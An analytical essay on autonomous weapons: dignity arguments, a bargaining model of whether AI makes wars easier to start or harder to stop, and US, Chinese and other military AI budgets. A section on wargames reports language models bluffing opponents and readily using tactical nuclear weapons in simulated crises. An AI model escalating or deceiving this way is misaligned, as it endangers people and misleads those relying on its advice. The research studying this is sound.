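Critics also ask what the victim gains from a human decision, since a missile has the same effect whether a person or a machine launched it. Heyns (2017) answers that a human attacker may relent, so the victim keeps some hope of mercy. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. He adds that the prospect of death by algorithm affects people's dignity even before an attack, and that the way a life ends affects its meaning.

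The loss of mercy is real only where the attacker can see the victim. Stigler could see the damaged bomber, but a gun crew shelling a trench ten kilometres away cannot see who is in it. Heyns's other answers assume that people mind death by machine more than death by shellfire, which is plausible, but he offers it as a suggestion rather than a finding.

One person can wrong another without leaving them worse off. A judge who convicts a guilty man without reading the file has wronged him, even if a careful judge would have reached the same verdict. The dignity argument can therefore hold even if the victim would die either way, provided attackers have a duty to consider each victim.

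Bombs and mines cast doubt on that duty. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider the soldiers in it individually, and few people think that artillery violates the dignity of every soldier it kills. Heyns argues that landmines were banned partly because machines lack morality, but the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty begins by citing the civilians whom mines kill and maim, and the states that joined it kept their artillery.

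Heyns partly accepts the point. He asks that a human deliberate at some stage of the process that leads to the attack, not over every shot. He allows that programming the weapon could be enough if people keep a real power to override it. This exempts artillery from his argument, but also some autonomous weapons. A commander who studies a trench and sends a drone to attack the soldiers there within ten minutes has deliberated about as much as one who shells it. The objection is much stronger against a drone that roams for hours and kills people its commander knew nothing about.

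Amanda Sharkey (2018), a British researcher in robot ethics, reviewed the dignity arguments and their critics. She concluded that autonomous weapons may offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, and she advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, reports that other scholars think the related idea of humanity is too vague to settle anything.

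### Who may decide to kill

In 2012 the American philosopher Peter Asaro made an argument about the attacker's authority, which does not depend on how the victim fares:

1. Nobody has the authority to kill without deliberating about whether the killing is justified.
2. People can delegate only the authority they have.
3. A machine cannot deliberate in the required sense, because it cannot grasp the value of a life.
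4. Nobody may therefore delegate a decision to kill to a machine.

Asaro stressed judgement more than the value of life. He thought that applying the laws of war always requires interpretation, and that a machine could never be an acceptable substitute for a person, however well it performed. Human Rights Watch argues from the value of life, writing that machines lack the "uniquely human capacity" to understand or respect it because they are not alive.

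The third premise is safe to assume for today's drones, because a program that scores how closely a shape resembles a soldier does not understand what death is. It is less certain for future AI, because Human Rights Watch would have to explain why only living things can understand the value of a life.

A defender of the weapons could reply that no one delegates anything, because the commander has already decided to kill whoever fits a description in a certain area, and the drone carries out that decision as a shell would. The dispute is then about whether deciding in advance to kill unknown people counts as deliberation. Asaro would say it doesn't, because he wants an informed human decision for each use of force.

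Human involvement doesn't guarantee deliberation either. In Inter Press Service's *Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the peace campaigner David Swanson said that armies order young people, under threat of severe punishment, to fire missiles at people thousands of miles away. He thought this had "dubious moral superiority" over releasing killer robots.

### Machines without fear or anger

In the same article, Simon Adams, a human rights professor, objected to leaving killing to "emotionless, faceless machines". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, regards the lack of emotion as an advantage because robots do not panic or take revenge. He has cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

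Arkin proposed fitting military robots with an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks any that would break them. A robot could also take risks that no army would ask of a soldier. It could approach an unidentified figure that a frightened soldier might shoot at, and fire only if the figure fired first.

In *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, Arkin (2016) argued that autonomous weapons could become a "moral imperative" if they reduced civilian deaths, though he warned against deploying them hastily. In another article, he recommended them only for high-intensity wars between states and for narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter.

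Asaro's argument does not depend on results, so these points do not refute it, but they do make his conclusion harder to accept. Asaro replied that if software distinguishes civilians from soldiers better than people do, armies should use it to advise soldiers. He added that remote control already removes much of the fear, because the operator is not in danger.

This is a good reply as long as the radio link works. When the link is jammed, an army may have to choose between an autonomous weapon and frightened infantry, and Arkin's comparison matters in that case. But his cautious robot is quite unlike the drones now flying in Ukraine, because a drone that attacks by exploding cannot wait for the other side to shoot first and then return fire.

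Heyns also fears that removing anger would remove compassion. Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law would let them kill, and a machine set to the legal limit would not. Programmers could set a stricter limit, such as forbidding attacks on anyone running away, but Heyns expects the arms market to favour machines that use all the force the law allows. It's hard to say which effect is larger, because there is no good measure of how often soldiers show mercy compared with how often they kill out of rage.

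In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still thinks it is wrong in those settings, because the rule against attacking civilians exists partly to express respect for people, not only to limit deaths. In his view, an army that leaves the killing to machines fails to respect its enemies' humanity.

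### Reducing people to data

The campaign against these weapons prefers the term "digital dehumanisation". Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) defines it as a process that reduces people to data and then uses the data to make decisions that harm them. Applied to weapons, the argument is roughly this:

1. An autonomous weapon registers a person only as sensor data, such as weight, heat or movement.
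2. It attacks if the data match a target profile, and no human takes part in that decision.
3. Killing people in this way means processing them as objects.
4. It is wrong to process people as objects, so it is wrong to use autonomous weapons against them.

The paper concedes that automated decisions about people are not always a problem. It places weapons at the severe end of a scale that also includes refused loans and wrongful arrests.

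Reducing people to data cannot be all that is wrong with these weapons. An unguided bomb collects no data about anyone and kills whoever is nearby. A weapon that detected a child and did not fire would surely be better than that bomb, even though it had reduced the child to data. The objection must therefore also rest on the absence of a human decision, which makes it much more like Asaro's.

Another concern is which people a machine misidentifies. Stop Killer Robots argued in a submission to the UN that AI systems inevitably reproduce society's biases. Its *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) cites the worry that a weapon might treat a disabled person's assistive device as a sign of a threat. Suppose soldiers and a machine each wrongly shoot ten people in every thousand they meet. If the soldiers' victims are a cross-section of the population and most of the machine's victims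 use crutches, the machine is less fair even though it is equally accurate. Soldiers have prejudices too, but every copy of a program will make the same kind of mistake.

### A machine that is more accurate than the available soldiers

Suppose a commander must take a village where heavy jamming rules out both remote control and software advice. The only troops available are poorly trained and would probably kill ten civilians by mistake, while an autonomous weapon would probably kill four.

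In 2013 Heyns wrote that if machine killing is inherently wrong, no other consideration can justify it. He was less absolute in his 2017 article, where he called for weighing all the advantages and disadvantages. But he also compared a ban on full autonomy to the ban on torture, which holds even when torture might save lives.

The comparison with torture is unconvincing because torturing a prisoner is unlawful by any method, while the commander may lawfully kill the enemy soldiers in the village by other means. The weapon would save six civilians, and a villager who didn't know whether she would be one of them would have good reason to prefer it. Here the lives saved should outweigh the loss of dignity. They might not if the weapon reduced deaths only from ten to nine and both figures were very uncertain.

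A general ban could be right even if it led to the wrong outcome in this village. Heyns notes that an army could sometimes use anti-personnel mines lawfully, but that the risk of abuse is high enough to justify banning them altogether. An exception for machines that outperform the available soldiers would invite similar abuse, because the army that wanted to use the weapon would also hold the test results.

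### A machine that defends a hospital

A gun that shoots down rockets and drones heading for a hospital raises none of these objections, because its targets have no people in them.

A gun that shoots at people is harder to judge. Heyns's 2013 report describes sentry robots made by Samsung Techwin for the border between the two Koreas, which were operated by humans but also had an automatic mode. Suppose a hospital has such a gun but no guards, its communications have failed, and gunmen are coming to kill the patients.

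If Asaro is right, it would be wrong for the staff to switch the gun to automatic, which is hard to accept. They have thought about whom it will shoot and why in marking a perimeter, putting up warnings and turning the gun on, and the gunmen can still turn back. The patients' claim to protection also seems stronger than the gunmen's claim to have a human decide their fate. Either human deliberation in advance is sometimes enough, or the need to defend innocent people can override the duty to deliberate.

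The example is persuasive partly because it assumes that everyone approaching is a murderer. At a real hospital, a father might run towards the door with an injured child in his arms and a rifle on his back. If somebody can operate the gun remotely, there is little reason to use the automatic mode.

### A machine that attacks only vehicles

Suppose a drone looks only for military trucks and finds one with three soldiers inside. The ICRC's proposal would permit an attack on the truck, within limits, but would ban a drone that looked for the same three soldiers on foot. In both cases the soldiers are lawful targets, and no human has considered them individually.

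The dignity argument gives no reason to prefer the drone that hunts trucks to one that targets people. Heyns writes that a person attacked by an autonomous weapon becomes an object to destroy, and that this is "even more clearly the case" for incidental casualties. Asaro's principle also covers the soldiers in the truck, because it applies to any decision to take a life.

The argument about digital dehumanisation fits the ICRC's line somewhat better, because the drone never classifies the soldiers as people to kill. But ignoring people is hardly more respectful than classifying them. Stop Killer Robots also writes that for machines there is no difference between a "who" and a "what". If so, it is hard to see why a soldier's dignity should depend on whether the target profile describes the soldier or the truck.

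A better defence of the line between targeting people and targeting objects appeals to intention. Many philosophers think it is worse to aim at someone's death than to cause it as a foreseen side effect. An attack on a truck can succeed even if the soldiers inside escape, whereas an attack on the soldiers succeeds only if it kills or injures them. But this difference depends on what the commander wants, not on what the software detects. A commander might send truck-hunting drones mainly to kill drivers, because trained drivers are harder to replace than trucks.

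There are also practical reasons to treat weapons that target people differently from those that target vehicles. Software may miss a soldier's surrender, whereas a drone that recognises tanks reliably will seldom kill a civilian inside one, because almost everyone in a tank is a combatant.

These practical reasons give the line moral weight, because it would prevent wrongful killings. But they would weaken if software became good at recognising surrender, whereas Heyns meant the dignity argument to hold however good the software became. States that applied that argument consistently would have to draw a stricter line, between attacks that are likely to kill people and attacks that are not. Ships could still shoot down missiles automatically and drones could hunt unstaffed radars, but no autonomous weapon could attack a crewed tank without closer human control.

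## Whether AI makes wars easier to start and harder to stop

In their August appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric also wrote that new weapons "make it easier to wage war", but they did not explain how. Other writers have suggested that leaders may attack more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, that fast machines may leave less time to defuse a crisis, and that faulty software may mislead decision-makers. Cheap machines may also let an army keep fighting after it would otherwise have run out of soldiers or money.

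AI probably makes limited attacks easier to start, but there is little sign so far that it makes large wars more likely. Wars have become harder to end, but that trend began decades before armies had useful AI.

### Where the argument comes from

On 14 August 2026, the American magazine Foreign Policy published an essay on military AI and just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how it is right to fight. Four days later, Dirk Kruin summarised the essay for the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *AI maakt oorlog makkelijker om te beginnen* (2026). The full headline means "AI makes war easier to start — but harder to stop".

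According to Kruin, the essay warned that AI could make war more likely even if it hits targets more accurately, because leaders who expect a quick strike with few losses may give up on diplomacy sooner. It also argued that life-and-death decisions need time for doubt and for checking information, and that machine speed could remove that time. Both points are about how wars start or escalate. Kruin's summary gives no reason why a war would last longer, so the second half of the headline has little support.

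In March 2025, Ferguson's *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) had already argued that wars fought with machines would be easier to start and harder to finish. Guterres and Spoljaric, in their first joint appeal, had warned only about starting wars and "inadvertently escalating violence", as UN News (2023) reported.

### A bargaining model of war

The American political scientist James Fearon set out the standard model of why states fight in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two states would both do better by agreeing to roughly the outcome that fighting would produce, without fighting. Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

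Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1 to each of them. A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.6, and B thinks it would win with probability 0.55. Whoever won, each side would suffer losses worth 0.2 on the same scale. A expects 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from fighting, so it will accept any share above 0.4. B expects 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so it will concede up to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Both sides would therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gave A between 0.4 and 0.65.

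Now suppose machines replace many of the soldiers and the cost of war falls to 0.05 for each side. A wants at least 0.55. B expects 0.50 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.50, and no division satisfies both.

A deal exists if the gap between the two estimates of A's chance of winning is no larger than the two sides' combined costs. The gap here is 0.15, so a deal existed when the combined cost was 0.4 but not after it fell to 0.1.

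| Situation | A's chance, by A's estimate | A's chance, by B's estimate | Cost to A | Cost to B | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War costly for both | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Yes |
| War cheap for both | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| War cheap for A only | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes |
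| War cheap, estimates closer | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Yes |

If only A has the machines, the two sides can still make a deal, but A will demand more. The weapons might therefore lead to successful threats instead of wars. If the two sides roughly agree about who would win, they can settle even when both expect few losses from a war. Lower expected losses do not cause a war by themselves in this model, but they reduce how much the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal.

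The model relies on strong assumptions: each state is a single rational actor that is indifferent to risk, the winner takes everything, the two sides can divide the territory in any proportion, and both will keep to a deal. The estimates also stay fixed, whereas real negotiators learn from each other's offers. Fearon argues that disagreement lasts because each state knows things about its own strength that its rival does not, and has good reason to bluff.

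AI could make this worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that intelligence agencies can count ships and tanks, but have no good way to judge how well a rival's software would perform in battle. Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* describes a related problem for arms control, which has relied on counting tanks, missiles and chemical stocks. Software is easy to copy and modify, and a program for analysing pictures of crops may work on pictures of a battlefield, so states will find it hard to convince others that they are not getting stronger.

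The least realistic assumption is that the people who choose war bear its losses. A head of government rarely risks death at the front, so political consequences may matter most to the decision.

### Fewer soldiers at risk

Casualties reduce public support for a war. The political scientist John Mueller compared opinion polls with American losses in Korea and Vietnam and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, a government that used machines to keep its losses to 1,000 instead of 10,000 would have about 15 points more support. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later argued, from surveys during the Iraq war, that Americans tolerate casualties much better when they expect to win. If they are right, machines would increase support for an unpopular, failing war by less than Mueller's figure suggests.

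People also prefer force that puts fewer of their own soldiers in danger. In a CNN poll of September 2014, 76 percent of Americans favoured more air strikes against Islamic State, but only 38 percent favoured sending ground troops. Some of that difference must reflect the fear of a long occupation, which could lead people to oppose ground troops even if no soldiers died.

Experiments can separate these reasons better than polls. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke gave Americans descriptions of military operations that used different kinds of force, and found more support for drone strikes than for ground troops, although the effect also depended on other features of the operation. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 survey experiment that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when he told them the weapons would protect US troops.

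Low risk can also weaken legal checks. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, the Obama administration argued to Congress that a law limiting unauthorised hostilities to 60 days did not apply, partly because American forces faced no serious threat of casualties. Critics of autonomous weapons fear a similar effect, although the administration's argument did not depend on autonomy.

A drone pilot in Nevada is already safe, so letting software choose the targets would not make an American strike in Pakistan or Yemen any safer for Americans. Autonomy would save more lives in an army like Ukraine's, whose pilots work near the front and are themselves targets. It could also let a government with few trained pilots attack on a larger scale without recruiting more.

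Drones mostly made it easier to use limited force. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and the two countries never went to war. American presidents would probably not have ordered that many commando raids there instead.

Drone strikes worldwide rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four in five of the strikes since 2018, so the rise mostly reflects how two armies fight a war that Russia began with tanks, missiles and infantry.

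### Less time to call off a crisis

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it. He said he had done so ten minutes before the attack, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The episode supports both sides of the argument. Trump had time to change his mind, which an automatic response would not have allowed. But the drone had no crew, and that gave him a reason to change it.

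The American defence analyst Paul Scharre and others fear that losing that time could lead to a "flash war", a term they took from the stock market. In May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive US share prices down by about 9 percent within minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A military version might begin when a patrol drone mistakenly classifies an enemy drone's turn as an attack and fires. The enemy's defences shoot back and release drones against the patrol drone's launch site, which the first side's software identifies as the start of an offensive. The two countries could be exchanging fire before anyone in either capital knows about it, even though every system has followed its instructions. Nobody has the authority to halt both armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everybody.

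No flash war has happened so far, so the evidence comes from wargames. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran one about a crisis in East Asia between forces with many autonomous systems. In "Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines" (2020), they reported that the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. One wargame can show how this might happen, but not how likely it is.

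The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reported more reassuring results in 2022 from experimental wargames with national security professionals. Players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into risky places. However, they responded less forcefully when the other side shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore cause more incidents but make them less serious. Leaders could stop after a flash war that destroyed 200 machines in a minute, but they would be under great pressure to retaliate if it hit a barracks.

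Nuclear weapons leave much less room for error. AI Frontiers puts the traditional time for checking a warning of nuclear attack and choosing a response at about 15 to 30 minutes. New glide weapons, which use AI to help them manoeuvre around sensors, could cut this to less than ten. In the Cuban missile crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous American options in the first days and had time to drop them. The time is lost mainly because the missile flies where radar cannot detect it until late. AI helps to steer the missile, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not restore that time.

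Speed may also reward whoever attacks first. In Fearon's model, this can lead to war even when both sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, and both believe that whoever strikes first will win it with probability 0.6. If war costs each side 0.05, each expects 0.55 from striking first and will accept nothing less. Those shares add up to 1.10, so no settlement can satisfy both. If war costs each side 0.2, each needs only 0.4 and they can settle.

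Whether AI makes wars easier to start depends on what leaders believe about it, and they may be wrong. Before the First World War, many European commanders thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and according to AI Frontiers, there is a similar belief about AI today. The commanders had already acted on their belief by the time the war showed that these technologies favoured the defender.

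Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October that opaque, fast AI systems were raising the risk of miscalculation and "unintended escalation", according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). He also described a possible remedy, a mechanism the United States had proposed in September through which it and China would warn each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A warning could not stop an exchange that lasts 40 seconds, but it could help the two governments agree that the exchange was an accident.

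### Advice from language models

Leaders could also start a war because of bad advice from software. In Fearon's model, bias matters when it makes both sides too confident. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and their estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by 0.15. A deal is still possible because the gap is smaller than the combined cost of 0.2. If each side's software overstates that side's chances by 0.05, the gap grows to 0.25 and there is no longer a deal both would accept.

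The best-known experiment on AI in a crisis is "AI Arms and Influence", published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, sent a signal to its opponent and picked an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal did not have to match the action, so the models could bluff.

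The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). According to Vision of Humanity, they threatened strategic nuclear attacks, the kind aimed at an enemy's cities and main forces, in 16 games (76 percent). Actual strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in crises without a fixed end and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

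The headline figure describes how these models behaved in this game, not what AI would do in a real crisis. An earlier experiment gave quite different results. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five older models run eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, often unpredictably, but they rarely used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got different results again by changing the rules. Their AI players led two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

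League and Dawson suggest that the objective may cause the escalation more than the model's character does. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a competing explanation. They think models have learned from texts full of deterrence theory and coercion, with much less about how crises calm down. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to be sure. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and either difference might explain the results.

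If the objective is the cause, this is only partly good news, because real governments in a border dispute usually want to resolve it on their own terms. An official might well give a military planning tool that same objective.

A fair test would have people play the same game, since human players also tend to take more action than real leaders would. League and Dawson note that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. Without human results from Payne's game, the 95 percent figure shows that the models used nuclear weapons readily, but not that they did so more readily than people would.

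Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run by language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. In many of these games, a language model both plays a country and decides what happens after each move, so the game can escalate because of how the model describes events, whatever the players intended. For now, he would use the games to find weaknesses in AI advisers.

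AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would hand over a nuclear decision to AI or follow its advice against their own judgement. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and American law also calls for a human in the loop. These safeguards make it unlikely that a machine will launch missiles on its own, but they do less to stop a president from relying on an intelligence summary without knowing that software exaggerated the threat, which is a much more ordinary way for AI to affect a decision.

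AI Frontiers also reports that nobody has linked the decision to go to war with Iran in 2026 to such advice. AI helped the attackers find targets after the war began, and US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks.

### The case that AI could prevent wars

In July 2025, Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND considered how AI might cause a major war between states and concluded that it probably would not. They wrote that "AI's net effect may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability".

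Fearon's model shows one way this could happen. If satellite images and good analysis give both sides a more accurate picture of the military balance, their estimates should move closer together, as in the last row of the table. Better surveillance would also make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret. But these effects depend on whether the information is good and both sides believe it. AI Frontiers describes Chinese wargames in which each side's AI tries to distort what the other side's AI perceives, and such deception would push the estimates apart again.

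RAND's assessment is an expert judgement, not a measurement, and it is qualified by the word "may". It concerns major wars between states, so it could be right even if AI led to many more drone strikes on militants or more fighting between rebels and weak governments. RAND's earlier wargame does not contradict it, since a technology could make crises less common but more dangerous once they begin.

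Cheap weapons can also help prevent an attack, because a defender can use them to increase an invader's losses. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invaded, creating an "unmanned hellscape" that would give other forces a month to arrive. In the model, such a plan increases the attacker's losses from war and lowers its chance of winning, so it will accept less in negotiations. Countries with few soldiers would gain most from this kind of defense.

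Cheap drones also help an attacker who wants to inflict damage rather than take territory. According to the American magazine Commonweal, an Iranian Shahed drone costs $35,000 or less to make, while the interceptors that US forces fire at it can cost up to $3 million. Such drones seem to make it harder to conquer land and easier to bombard a city or an oil terminal, which could lead to fewer invasions and more raids.

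It is therefore fair to say that AI makes strikes, raids and campaigns from the air easier to start. The claim is much weaker for large wars. Governments start those for reasons such as territory and fear of a rival's growing strength, and they expect heavy losses even with many machines. The AI race could add to that fear, since a state that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead might prefer to fight before that happens. This is still a hypothesis, and no government has yet gone to war for that reason.

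### Whether wars have become harder to stop

Far fewer wars now end decisively. According to the Institute for Economics and Peace, the share of conflicts ending in a clear victory fell from 49 percent in the 1970s to 9 percent in the 2010s, and the share ending in a peace agreement fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. These figures don't measure how long conflicts last, but they fit the common impression that wars now drag on or merely pause.

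AI cannot have caused a decline that was nearly complete by the 2010s. *Why Are Wars Increasingly Difficult to End?* (Rand, Rose and colleagues, 2026) offers more likely causes. Gideon Rose, a foreign policy scholar, points to economic and political ties that give more outsiders a reason to keep a losing side in the war. Dafna Rand, a former US assistant secretary of state, thinks on-and-off pauses and frozen conflicts are now more likely than a settlement or victory, and expects the same in Iran. She adds that the United States tends to lose influence over its partners as a war goes on, even when it supplies the money and weapons.

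Older research supports the point about outside intervention. Patrick Regan examined 150 civil conflicts between 1945 and 1999 and found that intervention by other countries tended to make them longer. Other countries may be more likely to intervene in wars that would have been long anyway, so intervention probably doesn't explain all of the extra length.

Drones could add to this by giving outsiders a cheap, useful weapon to send. Commonweal reports that both sides in Sudan's civil war get inexpensive Chinese-made drones and use them in daily attacks. A militia that could never maintain an air force can now bomb towns far from its own territory. But the war began in 2023 and was already long and brutal before these attacks, so the drones may have affected who dies more than how long the war lasts.

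A war also becomes easier to continue when each month brings smaller losses. Suppose a government will accept total losses worth 20% of the prize before it settles. If it loses 2% of the prize's value each month, it can fight for ten months. If it loses 0.5%, it can fight for 40. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the possibility that cheap weapons may not reduce monthly losses. An army may buy so many drones that it spends as much as before, and the enemy's drones still destroy its power stations and kill its soldiers.

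The argument that AI prolongs wars is more convincing about people than about money. An army usually runs short of willing soldiers before its government runs out of things to spend money on, and machines can partly replace soldiers. Ukraine is the clearest example. Commonweal credits fleets of cheap drones with helping Ukraine hold the line against a larger army. In one sense the drones have prolonged the war, since Russia might have won sooner without them. Few Ukrainians would hold that against the drones, because judging weapons by whether they prolong wars counts a quick conquest as a success.

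Drones can shorten a war when only one side uses them well. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence in Nagorno-Karabakh, and the war ended in 44 days. Artillery and infantry mattered too, but the drones clearly helped. If both sides had used similar numbers of drones, the result might have looked more like the stalemate in Ukraine.

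The American campaign in Iran shows that fast, AI-assisted targeting does not guarantee a quick end to a war. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed there as it had before, even with AI. Air forces had trouble bombing governments into surrender long before computers picked targets, though AI may have encouraged leaders to believe they had solved this problem.

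Autonomous weapons can also keep attacking after a ceasefire begins. Suppose two governments agree to a ceasefire at noon. A drone launched at 11.30 with no radio link and an hour of battery may still find and attack a truck at 12.20. Commanders can avoid this by fitting a timer and stopping launches early, and a single late strike need not end a truce. But the side that was hit would have to believe the strike was an accident, when the two sides trust each other least. Mines are the extreme case, since they go on killing people for decades after a war ends.

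It is therefore plausible that AI makes some wars harder to stop, mainly those in which both sides can get cheap drones from abroad and would otherwise run short of soldiers. There is almost no evidence for this as a general claim about AI. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare wars with similar armies, outside support and aims but different access to these weapons, and so far there have been too few such wars for a useful comparison.

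## Military AI spending by the United States, China, Ukraine and India

Of the four countries, the United States has announced the largest plans. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. The regular budget bills contained only a small part of that money. Ukraine and India have much smaller programmes in dollar terms. Outsiders estimate China's spending from its purchase notices.

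### What the figures count

If an army buys a drone with onboard recognition software, the cost could appear under drones, autonomy or AI software, so anyone who adds up the three totals may count it three times.

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget category in its request for 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for the category, including $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. Most of the rest was for software and other shared technology.

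The category includes remotely operated systems, including aircraft whose pilots choose every target. Sherman (2025) reported in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* that the money is also spread across 348 budget lines. The total doesn't show how much would pay for weapons that select their own targets.

Published figures also leave out secret programmes. Requested money can't be spent until Congress authorises the programmes and then appropriates the funds, and it can change the amounts at either stage.

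### The United States

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) would receive the $54.6 billion. The group is part of US Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026), and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calculated that DAWG's budget would grow by 24,070 percent, from $225.9 million in 2026. That percentage is correct but greatly exaggerates the growth in American drone spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, whereas the 2026 figure paid for one small office. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for all autonomous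 systems in 2026, which gives a roughly fourfold increase, though this is still approximate because the new figure also includes logistics.

The Pentagon wants another $21 billion for munitions, anti-drone defences, and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That would bring the total to about $75 billion. The DAWG money alone would exceed Ukraine's defence budget, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).

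But Congress may never provide most of the money. Only $1 billion of the DAWG request is in the regular annual budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June about passing another one for defence. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) found that the House and two congressional committees had backed the $1 billion, but that Congress had enacted neither of the main defence bills by 3 September. One of those committees also wanted to restrict the group's funds until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier laws required.

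The Senate Appropriations Committee's later bill, summarised in its *Defense, 2027*, adds $3 billion for the DAWG to the regular budget, spread across the armed services. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, the total would be about 7 percent of the original request but nearly 18 times what the group received in 2026.

The Pentagon also requested $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", all of it dependent on reconciliation. According to Vision of Humanity, the Pentagon's contract with Palantir for the Maven targeting software had grown by 165 percent in a year, to about $1.3 billion by May 2025.

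The department says it aims to combine crewed and uncrewed forces. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called in a January 2026 memo for AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth has also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which was still under development when the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it.

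### China

Chinese strategists call the kind of war they are preparing for "intelligentised". In their account, armies first mechanised by adding engines and armour, then "informatised" by connecting weapons and headquarters through networks. In an intelligentised army, AI would interpret the information in those networks, help commanders decide faster than the enemy, and control large numbers of uncrewed machines. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up its development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

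The doctrine covers command, logistics and cyber defence as well as weapons, so it doesn't show how many weapons China wants to select their own targets.

China's official defence budget for 2026 is about 1.9 trillion yuan, or roughly $275 billion, but this total is a poor guide to its AI spending. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 percent more than it announces. The low and high ends of that estimate differ by more than $100 billion a year, about twice the DAWG request.

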